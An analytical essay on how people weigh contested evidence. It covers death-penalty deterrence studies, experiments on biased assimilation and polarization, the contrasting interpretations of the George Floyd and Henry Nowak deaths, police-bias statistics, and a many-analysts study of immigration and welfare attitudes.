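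It is also unclear what potential murderers believe about the risk. Lawrence Katz, Steven Levitt and Ellen Shustorovich calculated that a death row prisoner's chance of being executed in a given year was only about twice an American man's chance of dying from accidents or violence. They doubted that a rational criminal would think much about this risk. But people often misjudge small risks. Some treat them as zero and so would not be deterred, while others exaggerate them after vivid reminders, so an execution would deter them more than the odds justify. We cannot tell from the murder figures which kind of person is more common among potential murderers.

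In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reviewed more than three decades of this research. It concluded that the studies do not show whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged, and advised policymakers not to rely on them. Its two main reasons were that the studies ignored the other punishments murderers faced, such as life in prison without parole, and made implausible assumptions about how potential murderers see the risk of execution.

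Some people were confident despite the weak evidence. Shepherd told Congress in 2004 that modern studies of deterrence were "unanimous", although Katz and his colleagues had found no robust evidence of deterrence the year before. Dudley Sharp, a campaigner on the same side, quotes an objection in *Death Penalty Deterrence* that Donohue and Wolfers published in a law review and that their paper would probably not have survived blind review at a leading economics journal. That may be a fair complaint about the journal, but it does not explain why small changes in method have such large effects.

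### Two invented studies

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied how people with firm views respond to evidence like this. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent opinions on the death penalty. Half supported it and half opposed it, and both groups thought existing research backed their view.

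Each student read about two made-up studies. One compared states' murder rates before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found that it did not, and the psychologists swapped the two results for half the students. So the methods alone could not explain any disagreement between supporters and opponents about which study was better.

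The students first saw only a study's result and rated how it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. Next they read about its method, along with criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote short essays explaining these ratings, and again rated how their views had changed. Then they did the same with the other study.

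Both groups rated the study that supported their view as better and more convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes two supporters of the death penalty who had read about studies that used the same method but reached opposite results. One praised the researchers for using "a carefully selected group of states", while the other found "too many flaws in the picking of the states".

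By the end, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents that they had moved 1.7 points against it, a divergence called attitude polarization. When they had seen only a study's results, both groups reported moving in the direction of those results. But after reading the details of the study against deterrence, supporters said it had moved them 0.7 points towards the death penalty.

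Many writers have treated biased assimilation and polarization as one discovery. They are different claims, and the evidence for polarization is much weaker.

### Asking people how they have changed

Lord and colleagues asked the students how far their opinion had moved, rather than asking for their opinion before and after and comparing the answers. People are not necessarily good at judging how much their opinion has changed. A supporter of the death penalty who has just spent an hour finding faults in the opposing study may well feel more certain than when she came in, and say so, even if she would answer a question about the death penalty the same way she did the week before.

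In four further studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization when people reported how their own attitudes to the death penalty had changed, especially among people with extreme views. They did not find it when they measured attitudes directly. Neutral readers who read the participants' essays did not notice significant polarization either.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that "polarization" could mean either that someone with a moderate view becomes more extreme or that someone with no view forms a moderate one. They counted only the first as polarization and found that it happened, but not often. They also had some participants write essays or discuss the topic instead of reading mixed evidence. Polarization was just as common in these groups, so the cause seems to be thinking about the subject, with or without new evidence.

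At least one study is an exception. In 1995 John McHoskey gave people evidence about the assassination of President Kennedy and found polarization even with a direct measure of attitudes. After reviewing the research, MacCoun judged the support for biased assimilation strong and the support for polarization weak, which still seems right.

### The missing comparison group

All 48 students in the original experiment read mixed evidence, so Lord and colleagues could not compare them with similar people who had read something else. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added that comparison. They recruited 683 people with clear views on the death penalty through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly gave each of them one of six pairs of invented studies. In three of the pairs, both studies found deterrence,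 both found that the death penalty increased crime, or both were inconclusive. The other three pairs combined different results.

The 118 people who read one study on each side had almost the same experience as the Stanford students. The table compares the two groups on the 1979 scales, using figures from the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*.

| Average answer, from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
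|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing was the study that did not? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| How has your support for the death penalty changed? | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

These results alone would suggest that Lord and colleagues were right on both points. But Guess and Coppock also asked participants, before and after they read the studies, to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the death penalty reduces crime. Supporters who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up about one point higher than supporters who read two against it. The difference was also about one point for opponents, so both groups had moved towards the evidence they read.

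This alone does not rule out polarization. If each group is moved more by the study it likes, a balanced pair could push the groups apart even though each study moves both groups in the same direction. The better test compares people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive ones. The mixed pair strengthened belief in deterrence by about 0.28 points among supporters and about 0.30 among opponents. The supporters' shift could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the groups moved apart.

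Opinions about the death penalty moved less than beliefs about deterrence. Reading two favourable studies instead of two unfavourable ones raised support by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the effect on opponents was too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect this if many people support or oppose the death penalty for moral reasons. It may also be partly due to the scale, which begins at 1. Opponents who read the mixed pair averaged about 1.8, so they had little room to become more opposed. The deterrence question leaves more room, so the answers to it are better evidence against polarization.

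Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed 2,122 Americans invented findings about gun control, which had little effect on anyone. In the other experiment, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage, and both supporters and opponents of a higher wage generally moved towards the position presented in the videos. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

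The 24 estimates are not independent, so their count is less decisive than it looks. The same people answered two questions in each experiment, so a fluke in one answer could appear in the other. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved the opposite way. They add that people may react differently when arguing with an opponent who insults them, and that outside an experiment people can avoid evidence they dislike.

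A smaller study found a similar pattern but differed on which side's opinions moved more. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) takes its name from Justice Thurgood Marshall, who thought that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. In the study, 187 undergraduates received information on only one side of the debate. Opponents became less opposed on average, and supporters did not change significantly. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, supporters' opinions of the death penalty moved more than opponents' did.

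*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) extends the argument to many other political issues. Coppock thinks that new information moves opposed groups in the same direction by about the same small amount, so they stay about as far apart as before. Someone who expected the groups to agree after reading the same studies would think they were stubborn, even though both had learned from them.

### Whether harder scrutiny is unreasonable

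Biased assimilation is well supported, and psychologists can partly explain it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and look harder for ways to refute them. Experts also show this bias. In a study by Jonathan Koehler that MacCoun describes, both believers in extrasensory perception and sceptics rated research more highly when it agreed with them, and the effect was stronger among the sceptics.

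In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly, who shares a name with the critic of Festinger's book, asks whether anything is wrong with this. He starts with a kind of reasoning that is plainly bad. Someone who believes that the death penalty deters murder might say that any evidence against deterrence must be misleading, so she can ignore it. This is a mistake because the new evidence may be a reason to give up the belief she is using to dismiss it. Her opinion would also depend on the order in which she heard things. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, she would believe whichever one she met first.

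But people in these experiments study unwelcome evidence more closely instead of ignoring it, and Kelly thinks each step of this can be reasonable. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty reads that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Because she doubts deterrence, she looks for another explanation and finds that the neighbour has much larger cities. This is a real weakness in the evidence, no matter who points it out or why they looked for it.

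A supporter who reads the same comparison already has an explanation that satisfies him, so he does not look for another. Each may then believe whatever is supported by the considerations they know of. They have read the same figures, but she knows of an explanation he has not thought of. Kelly compares this with scientists, who spend far more time trying to explain results that conflict with their theories than results that fit. Le Verrier, for example, did not look for a new planet to explain orbits that already agreed with Newton.

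Kelly argues, however, that someone who knows about this habit should become less confident, because she has probably found more faults in the opposing evidence than in the evidence for her own view. He compares her to a person who has heard only bad things about a man named Leopold and then learns that the informant was leaving out everything good. It was reasonable for that person to think badly of Leopold before learning this, but she should now reconsider.

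Kelly wrote when philosophers generally took polarization as an established fact, and he calls it well confirmed. But his argument does not depend on it, because unequal scrutiny is enough to keep two people in disagreement even if neither becomes more extreme. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* likewise argues that polarization does not necessarily mean anyone has reasoned badly, and polarization is consistent with Bayes' rule under some conditions.

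Kelly's defence fits the Stanford students less well. The psychologists had given them criticisms of both methods, so they did not have to find the weaknesses themselves. If the choice of states was a flaw, it was a flaw whether or not the study found deterrence. The students could reasonably doubt a surprising result, much as physicists doubted the report of neutrinos travelling faster than light. But MacCoun writes that Lord and colleagues thought the real fault came afterwards, when students counted their original beliefs twice by using evidence they had judged in light of those beliefs to strengthen them.

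MacCoun describes another reason why people might demand more of one side's evidence. A decision to accept a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If someone wants to minimise the expected harm from mistakes, she should accept the claim only when its probability is above:

harm of wrongly accepting it / (harm of wrongly accepting it + harm of wrongly rejecting it)

Suppose that two people both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the death penalty deters murder. One thinks that executing people for no benefit would be four times as bad as failing to prevent murders that executions would have prevented. She would support the death penalty only if the chance of deterrence were above 80 per cent, so she opposes it. The other thinks the reverse, which gives him a threshold of 20 per cent, so he supports it. Further studies of murder rates would bring them to the same decision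 only if they moved the shared estimate above 80 per cent or below 20 per cent. MacCoun notes that weighing the two errors differently can justify different decisions, but not different opinions about how strong a particular study is.

Anyone who looks for faults in deterrence research will find them. Ehrlich's opponents, for example, correctly found that his result depended on data from the 1960s. People who examine unwelcome findings more closely than welcome ones can therefore keep the dispute going for decades without inventing any objections.

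Lord and colleagues found a partial remedy in 1984. Telling people to be unbiased made no difference to how they rated the studies, but the bias disappeared when the psychologists asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. A supporter of the death penalty could try this with Ehrlich's work by imagining that the same model, relying on the same seven years, had shown that each execution causes eight murders.

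## Two filmed deaths and the political stories told about them

Comparing two real deaths is roughly the same exercise as imagining a study with the opposite result. Cameras recorded police officers restraining George Floyd, who was Black, in Minneapolis in 2020 and Henry Nowak, who was white, in Southampton in 2025. Both men told the officers they could not breathe. People on the left mostly treated Floyd's death as part of a larger pattern and Nowak's as an isolated tragedy, and people on the right mostly did the reverse.

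The two sides agreed on most of what the cameras showed. They disagreed about the explanatory narratives, meaning which events to include, what caused them and what they show about the world.

### What the cameras recorded

On 25 May 2020 police arrested George Floyd after a shop worker said he had paid with a counterfeit $20 note. Derek Chauvin, a white officer, knelt on Floyd's neck for about nine and a half minutes while he lay handcuffed and face down. A bystander filmed it. The medical examiner ruled the death a homicide but also listed heart disease and drugs as contributing conditions. In April 2021 a jury convicted Chauvin of murder.

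Late on 3 December 2025, Vickrum Digwa, a 22-year-old Sikh, stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, in a Southampton street. Digwa falsely told the police that Nowak had racially abused and attacked him, and officers handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying, according to Reuters' *UK police watchdog probes two officers over handling of Henry Nowak case* (2026). When Nowak said he had been stabbed, one officer answered, "I don't think you have, mate." A jury found Digwa guilty of murder in May 2026, and the police then released some of the officers' body-camera footage.

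In his sentencing remarks, *The King -v- Vickrum Singh Digwa* (Mousley, 2026), the judge was sure that Nowak had said nothing racist. He found that no treatment could have saved Nowak, however quickly it came, and that Nowak had been in handcuffs for about a minute when his condition worsened and the arresting officer began CPR. The broadcaster DW had reported that Nowak died while handcuffed, which is hard to reconcile with that last finding.

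The footage does not show why the officers acted as they did. The judge said they honestly believed they had grounds for an arrest, because it was dark, the wound was hard to see and Digwa's story was convincing. He added that people under arrest sometimes fake injuries. The judge's explanation does not require the officers to have cared about anyone's race, but it does not rule that out. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), is investigating two officers for potential gross misconduct and examining whether race, religion or assumptions about community tensions affected their decisions.

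The Floyd case has a similar gap. Keith Ellison, the Minnesota attorney general whose office prosecuted Chauvin, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2021 that prosecutors had no evidence Chauvin had taken Floyd's race into account.

### Left and right change places

In *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams compares how people interpreted the two deaths. After Floyd's death, liberals and progressives across the Western world called for a reckoning with racism, which they saw in institutions as well as in Chauvin. Conservatives stressed the details of the case, including Floyd's criminal record, doubted that race had mattered, and publicised police killings of white people that had received much less attention.

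After Nowak's death, the populist right called for a reckoning. Its supporters said that British policing was "two-tier", treating white people worse than minorities, and that anti-racist ideology had taught officers to take an accusation of racism more seriously than a stabbing. Liberals and progressives now stressed that the case was unusual, and many thought the real danger was the far right exploiting it. One Labour MP said nobody should politicise the case.

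Williams calls this interpretive polarization. He borrows the idea from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in 1922 that the modern world is too large for anyone to know directly, so people depend on simplified pictures of it and mistake the pictures for the world. Williams also thinks people disagree less about plain facts than many have feared, and that the fear arose partly because surveys exaggerated how common false beliefs are.

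Both sides could interpret the two deaths differently without being hypocrites. Someone with good evidence that police mistreat Black people often and white people rarely should regard Floyd's death as typical and Nowak's as an exception, and someone with good evidence of the reverse should do the opposite. But the exchange of roles suggests that the films themselves had very little effect on people's conclusions, and that most people were relying on what they already believed about the police.

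One death is weak evidence about a whole system. Suppose that police who treat everyone alike would still cause, on average, two scandals of this kind in ten years, and that bias against the victim's group would double that number. If scandals happen independently, the chance of at least one in ten years is 86 per cent without bias and 98 per cent with it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. Even four scandals in ten years would favour bias by only about 2.2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but any country with many thousands of arrests will have some terrible ones whether or not its police are biased, and those are the ones everybody sees.

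Each side also claimed that events would have gone differently if the races had been different. Progressives said Floyd would have lived if he had been white. The right said officers would never have treated a Sikh teenager this way if a white man had stabbed him and accused him of racism. Nobody can rerun either night to test these claims, but people often extend them into broader ones that a single case can refute. In 2016 police in Dallas held Tony Timpa, a white man who had called them for help, face down for about 14 minutes, and he died. In 1998 a camera in a Hull police station recorded officers talking while Christopher Alder, a Black former soldier who they thought was faking, lay dying in handcuffs on the floor.

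These cases refute "this never happens to white people" and "British police never disbelieve a dying man from a minority", but not the weaker claim that most people on either side would make if challenged, which is that it happens to one group more often.

The argument in Britain has since moved from the film to what politicians say about it. In November 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised police chiefs that she would tackle a "corrosive and growing perception of two-tier policing", according to the headline on One News Page (2026). Royle's *Labour gives in to far right lies over ‘two-tier’ policing* (2026), in the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, accused her of caving in. The next day, Bayliss's *Shabana Mahmood is in denial about two-tier policing* (2026) complained that she had criticised the police for things they supposedly were not doing. The word "perception" allows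 both readings because it commits her to the view that many people believe in two-tier policing, which neither critic would deny, but leaves open whether they are right.

### One video, two protests

An American experiment suggests that people may see different things, whereas Williams assumes that they saw the same thing and interpreted it differently. For *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed about 200 adults a video of a demonstration outside a building. They told half the viewers that it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic. They told the rest that it was a protest outside a campus military recruitment centre against the rule that then barred openly gay people from the armed forces.

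The participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit brought by demonstrators whose protest the police had broken up. The police said that the demonstrators had threatened people and blocked them from entering the building, which the demonstrators denied. The jurors had to decide what had happened, whatever they thought of the cause.

The researchers had also measured each person's general outlook. Hierarchical individualists favour traditional authority and free markets, while egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective provision. The table gives the percentage of each of these opposed groups that saw the demonstrators blocking people.

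| Who saw blocking? | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% |

Each group saw more blocking when it was likely to dislike the cause. Kahan and colleagues report that people also disagreed sharply with others who shared their outlook but had heard the other description. This is the most informative result of the experiment because it rules out the explanation that some kinds of people are simply stricter about protests.

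This result goes further than biased assimilation in the death-penalty experiments, because people disagreed about something close to one of Popper's basic statements rather than about how good a study was. However, the experiment was small. If the four combinations of outlook were about equally common, each percentage is based on about 25 people and could easily be wrong by ten points. The two groups moved apart by 42 points in total, with a standard error of about 18, which is fair evidence that the description mattered but a poor estimate of how much.

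"Blocking" is also a loose word. If a demonstrator stands in a doorway and steps aside when asked, it is unclear whether he blocked it, and people may decide in favour of the side they like. They would probably have agreed much more about how many demonstrators there were. Similarly, viewers of the two deaths can agree on how long Chauvin knelt, and a jury agreed unanimously that he had committed murder. Whether an officer in Southampton sounded dismissive or only mistaken is more open to interpretation, as blocking is.

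### Popper on interpretations of history

Popper considered rival narratives of this kind during the Second World War, and discussed them in *The Poverty of Historicism* and in chapter 25 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He argued that nobody can write history without a point of view, because historians must choose among infinitely many facts. One historian may tell the story of class struggle, another that of religious ideas and a third that of scientific progress. Popper did not object to any of these, but he complained that people mistake them for theories that the facts have confirmed.

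Popper thought the facts usually cannot confirm or refute accounts of history, even when everyone involved is honest. A physicist who doubts a theory can run a new experiment, but a historian has only the surviving records, which people made because something interested them at the time. If those people shared the historian's point of view, their records will tend to fit it, and there may be no others. Popper called such accounts "general interpretations" to distinguish them from scientific theories, and accepted that they are often circular.

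Filmed deaths fit this description well. Activists and journalists share the films that illustrate a story they already tell, so a person who follows only one side's news will see case after case that agrees with that story. The record of a single case can be selective too. In June 2026 the IOPC's *Statement regarding our investigation into contact Hampshire and Isle of Wight officers* (2026) noted that the force had released only a few minutes of footage.

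Popper held that some interpretations are better than others, and he gave three grounds for judging them. Some interpretations conflict with the accepted records. Others avoid conflict only by adding auxiliary assumptions, and the more they need, the worse they are. Others fail to connect facts that a rival can connect.

These grounds count against some versions of both stories. The claim that officers left Nowak in handcuffs until he died conflicts with the judge's findings, and the medical examiner and the jury both rejected the claim that drugs alone killed Floyd. The last ground counts against anyone who only calls a death isolated, because that doesn't explain why the officers behaved as they did. The death may still be isolated, since some events are unconnected. A narrative that connects everything may invent the connections, and Popper's criterion doesn't guard against that very well.

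Popper also noticed that two histories can differ without contradicting each other. One could describe progress towards freedom, including the fight against slavery, and another could describe oppression, including what white people did to other races. He compared these to two views of a landscape from different places. In the same way, British police might treat Black people worse in street searches and also be too quick to believe an accusation of racism. Many people treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence against the other.

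Popper asked historians to state their point of view openly and remember that it is one of many. He added that the more specific hypotheses within an interpretation can often be tested quite well, and both political stories contain some. Any discrimination by police should show up in how often they use force on comparable people, and any discrimination by prosecutors and judges should show up in charges and sentences.

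### What police records can show

The economist Roland Fryer tried to test the American story in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, which he circulated in 2016 and published in 2019. In New York's records of police street stops, Black and Hispanic people were more than 50 per cent more likely than white people to experience some force, such as being pushed against a wall. Allowing for the circumstances of the stop reduced the gap but did not remove it. For shootings, where his most detailed data came from Houston, he found no racial difference.

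Each side could quote half of Fryer's findings. The results surprised him, and to his credit he published both halves. He also warned that the police departments that gave him data might not be typical.

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that researchers cannot answer the question from such records without strong assumptions. Police record the people they stop, but not the people they see and don't stop. If they stop Black people on weaker grounds, the records will include many Black people who were doing nothing serious and gave officers little reason to use force. That lowers the rate of force per stop for Black people and can hide discrimination.

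Invented figures show how. Suppose that officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people who behave identically.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped over something serious | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 20 | 24 |
| Stopped over something trivial | 100 | 300 |
| Force used in those stops | 2 | 12 |
| Force per 100 stops | 11 | 9 |
| Force per 1,000 people seen | 22 | 36 |

These officers use force on Black people more often in serious stops and twice as often in trivial ones. Yet the overall rate of force per stop is slightly lower for Black people, because so many of their stops were trivial.

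A researcher could avoid the mistake by comparing stops of similar seriousness, and Fryer made many such adjustments. Knox and his colleagues reply that the records contain only the reasons the officer chose to write down. An officer may write "suspicious behaviour" both for a man trying car doors and for a man standing on a corner. When Knox's team reanalysed the New York data, they found that the usual method could severely underestimate discrimination.

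Their own corrected figures depend on an assumption about how many stops would not have happened if the person had been white, and that number is not in the records either. They give a range of answers for different assumptions, so two people can still pick different ends of it. Their argument shows that Fryer's finding of no difference is much weaker evidence than it seems, but it does not show that police discriminate in shootings. The economists Steven Durlauf and James Heckman came to a similar view in 2020, writing that his paper gave no credible evidence for or against discrimination in shootings. Fryer published a reply disputing their criticism.

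Other statisticians think Knox and his colleagues went too far. Johann Gaebler and co-workers argued in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022) that bias at one stage need not spoil a study of the next. A prosecutor, for example, decides from a file, so researchers who have the same information can compare similar cases even if police bias affected who was arrested. This seems right for prosecutors, but it helps less with officers on the street, who react to many things that nobody writes down.

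Some tests avoid the problem by finding a situation in which officers cannot easily see a driver's race. If officers choose drivers partly because they are Black, the Black share of drivers they stop should fall after dark. Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2020 with data from nearly 100 million American traffic stops. They compared stops at the same time of evening in lighter and darker parts of the year, and found that the share did fall after dark. The prediction was risky because there would have been no reason to expect this fall if officers ignored race. The result concerns traffic stops, though, and is not direct evidence about how Floyd died.

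### Testing the two-tier claim in Britain

In its general form, the two-tier claim is that the British authorities treat white people more harshly than others in the same circumstances. The best current figures for England and Wales are the Home Office's yearly statistics on police use of force, which include handcuffing, and its figures on stops and arrests. The Ministry of Justice's *Statistics on Ethnicity and the Criminal Justice System* covers what happens to people in the courts. The use-of-force figures have the weakness Knox and his colleagues described, and they also rely on officers' impressions of people's ethnicity.

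Charging decisions are easier to study. In 2023 the Crown Prosecution Service published a University of Leeds analysis of nearly 195,000 of its charging decisions. Prosecutors had charged about 70 per cent of white British suspects, the lowest rate of any group, and between 77 and 81 per cent of suspects of mixed ethnicity. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the type of offence. A Ministry of Justice study of Crown Court cases in 2015 found that Black offenders had 53 per cent higher odds of going to prison than white offenders in similar circumstances. If half of a group of white offenders went to prison, about 60 per cent of a comparable Black group would too.

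Both results are the opposite of what the general two-tier claim predicts. Its supporters can say that the studies did not account for differences in how serious the crimes were. They may be partly right, since the sentencing study could not include every aggravating or mitigating fact. Progressives make the same kind of objection to Fryer's work on shootings. Such an objection is worth considering if the person making it specifies which missing fact would explain the discrepancy, so that others can collect it.

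The figures do not refute every form of the two-tier claim. In 2025 the Sentencing Council drafted guidance telling courts that they would normally need a background report before sentencing an offender from an ethnic minority. Defenders saw it as a remedy for unequal sentences. Critics called it two-tier justice, and Parliament passed a law to stop it. So an official statistic that counted against the two-tier story helped to produce a policy that the story's supporters could cite.

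The narrower claim about Nowak is that the accusation of racism made officers believe the wrong man. His father said in a statement reported by GB News that police believed Digwa and did not handcuff him even when they arrested him. *Henry Nowak probe won't get to the heart of police failures* (Adler, 2026) reports that the family also said officers were too ready to present Nowak as the aggressor in a racist assault, and asked about his political views and the family's. If these accounts are accurate, the police took the accusation seriously. But they would have had to investigate it in any case, and officers might equally have believed Digwa because he was calm, uninjured and had relatives supporting him.

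The IOPC had not finished its investigation by November 2026. Alex Chalk, a former Lord Chancellor, is leading a separate review. Its first part is due by March 2027, but it concerns what the authorities knew about Digwa before the murder and how they treated the family afterwards, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary announces independent review into the murder of Henry Nowak* (2026). The second part has to wait for the IOPC.

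Even a clear finding about these two officers would not show how often such things happen. Researchers could find out from body-camera footage of calls where two people accused each other of assault, recording who was handcuffed, who was visibly hurt, the ethnicity of both, and whether either had alleged racism. If the two-tier story is right, a white person accused of racism should be much more likely to be handcuffed than someone accused of an ordinary assault. Before anyone watched the footage, the two sides would have to agree on the sample and on how large a difference would count. The people coding the handcuffing should not know what the allegation was.

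## Immigration and the welfare state: one dataset, 71 research teams

Fryer and his critics disagreed about what police records show largely because they disagreed about how to analyse them. In 2018 the social scientists Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke began an experiment to see how much the choice of analysis affects results. They gave research teams the same survey data and asked them all to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams' estimates of the effect ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

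The organisers found no sign that the researchers' politics had influenced the results. In January 2026 Breznau and the Harvard economist George Borjas reached the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, and two other researchers soon disputed it.

### The experiment

The claim is old in social science. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, for example, suggested that social security differs between North America and Europe because immigration made North America more ethnically diverse. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes how 161 researchers in 73 teams tested the claim.

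The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people whether the government should be responsible for six things: jobs, health care, housing, a decent living standard for the old, a decent living standard for the unemployed, and smaller differences in income. The organisers added immigration figures for 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016.

Each team first reproduced results from a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who had found little support for the claim. The team then designed the best test it could and submitted its plan before running the test. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, which removed one common motive for reporting a striking result.

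One team decided that nobody could test the claim reliably with these data, and another team's models produced no usable numbers. The other 71 teams submitted 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half showed no clear effect of immigration on support, about a quarter showed a significant reduction, and 17 per cent showed a significant increase.

The teams also gave their own conclusions, 89 in all because some teams gave two. They rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23 (26 per cent) and called it untestable in 12. Some of the rejections came from teams that had only failed to find a clear effect. The claim did not specify how large the effect should be, and a small reduction in support would often produce an estimate near zero, so such an estimate could not refute the claim in Popper's sense.

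Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 features that at least three teams shared, covering both the teams' methods and the researchers' experience and opinions. The methods explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' traits explained at most 1.2 per cent. About 95 per cent remained unexplained.

### Five defensible choices

Borjas and Breznau later identified five choices that together accounted for much of the difference in results between teams with opposed views on immigration. A competent researcher could defend either option for each choice.

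The first is whether to measure immigration as a stock (the percentage of the population born abroad) or a flow (net migration over a year). A country with many long-settled immigrants and few new arrivals has a high stock and a low flow. The stock is the better measure if people change their minds about welfare because they live among immigrants, and the flow is better if they react to sudden arrivals. The original claim mentions only "immigration", and sixteen teams treated the two measures as tests of separate hypotheses.

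Another choice is whether to combine the six survey questions into one score. Combining them reduces the effect of careless answers to any single question. But immigration might make people less willing to pay for unemployment benefits without changing their support for health care, and a combined score would hide this.

Teams also had to decide which countries and survey years to include. Using every country provides more information but means comparing countries with very different histories of immigration and welfare. The 2016 survey adds recent evidence, but a team that wants to test the 2014 finding as originally tested has a reason to use only the 1996 and 2006 surveys.

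Everyone interviewed in one country in one year has the same immigration figure, and the last choice is how to allow for this. There may be tens of thousands of interviews, but 31 countries and five surveys can give at most 155 country-years. Many researchers use multilevel models, which treat people as members of groups, while others use a simpler model and widen its margins of error. The reanalysis of deterrence studies showed how much such an adjustment can matter.

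The submitted models combined these choices in 58 different ways. No choice had much effect on its own, which helps explain why Breznau and colleagues could account for so little of the spread in results.

### How much the teams disagreed

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), the sociologist Per Engzell argues that the results are less alarming than they look. Engzell objects that the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one, since there were at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. Most of the teams' estimates were also close to zero, which agrees with Brady and Finnigan. That earlier paper reported 174 estimates with a similarly wide spread, so a reader of one ordinary study could already have seen much of the variation.

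Engzell also pointed out that much of the spread was between models from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the share between teams at 11.2 per cent, but argued that this was enough to produce opposed conclusions. This is a fair reply, because readers usually remember a study's conclusion rather than its twelve estimates.

The figure of 11.2 per cent also changes what the original result means. A team's politics and experience are the same for every model it submits, so they can explain only differences between teams, which make up about 11 per cent of the total variation. The 1.2 per cent they did explain is therefore about a tenth of what they could have explained, which is still small but much less striking than 1.2 per cent of the total.

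Some of the disagreement arose after the calculations, because teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The percentage of a team's estimates that were consistent with its conclusion explained only about a third of the differences in the conclusions.

### Whether politics guided the choices

Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 analysis compared teams with different opinions after adjusting for the methods they used, and found no clear difference in their estimates. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argue that the analysis should have looked for an effect of opinions on estimates through the choice of methods, which this adjustment removed.

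Suppose that method A always gives an estimate of −0.05 and method B always gives +0.05. If 80 per cent of anti-immigration teams choose A and 80 per cent of pro-immigration teams choose B, the two groups' average estimates are −0.03 and +0.03 respectively. Teams that use the same method get the same estimate whatever their politics, so a researcher who adjusts for method will find no effect of politics, even if politics led the teams to choose their methods.

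This argument is correct. An estimate of the whole effect of politics should not adjust for the choices through which politics may work. Borjas and Breznau therefore adjusted for each team's size, experience and academic disciplines, but not for its methods.

A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws, and normally as anti-immigration if at least one member wanted tougher laws. The rest counted as moderate.

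| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate before adjustment | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Adjusted difference from moderate teams | −0.057 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Average score from other participants | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

After adjustment, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. The five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive ones.

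These figures are more useful for comparing the teams than for measuring how much immigration changes support. Borjas and Breznau describe them as the change in the probability of support when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. One estimate in ten was −0.071 or lower. Taken literally, an estimate of −0.071 means that a ten-point rise in immigrants' share would cut support from about 80 per cent to 9 per cent, which is hard to believe.

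The last row of the table shows how other participants rated each team's design without knowing the team or its results. Both groups with strong views scored lower than the moderates. Borjas and Breznau suggest that peers recognised unusual designs that might produce extreme results, but concede that an unusual design may be closer to the truth.

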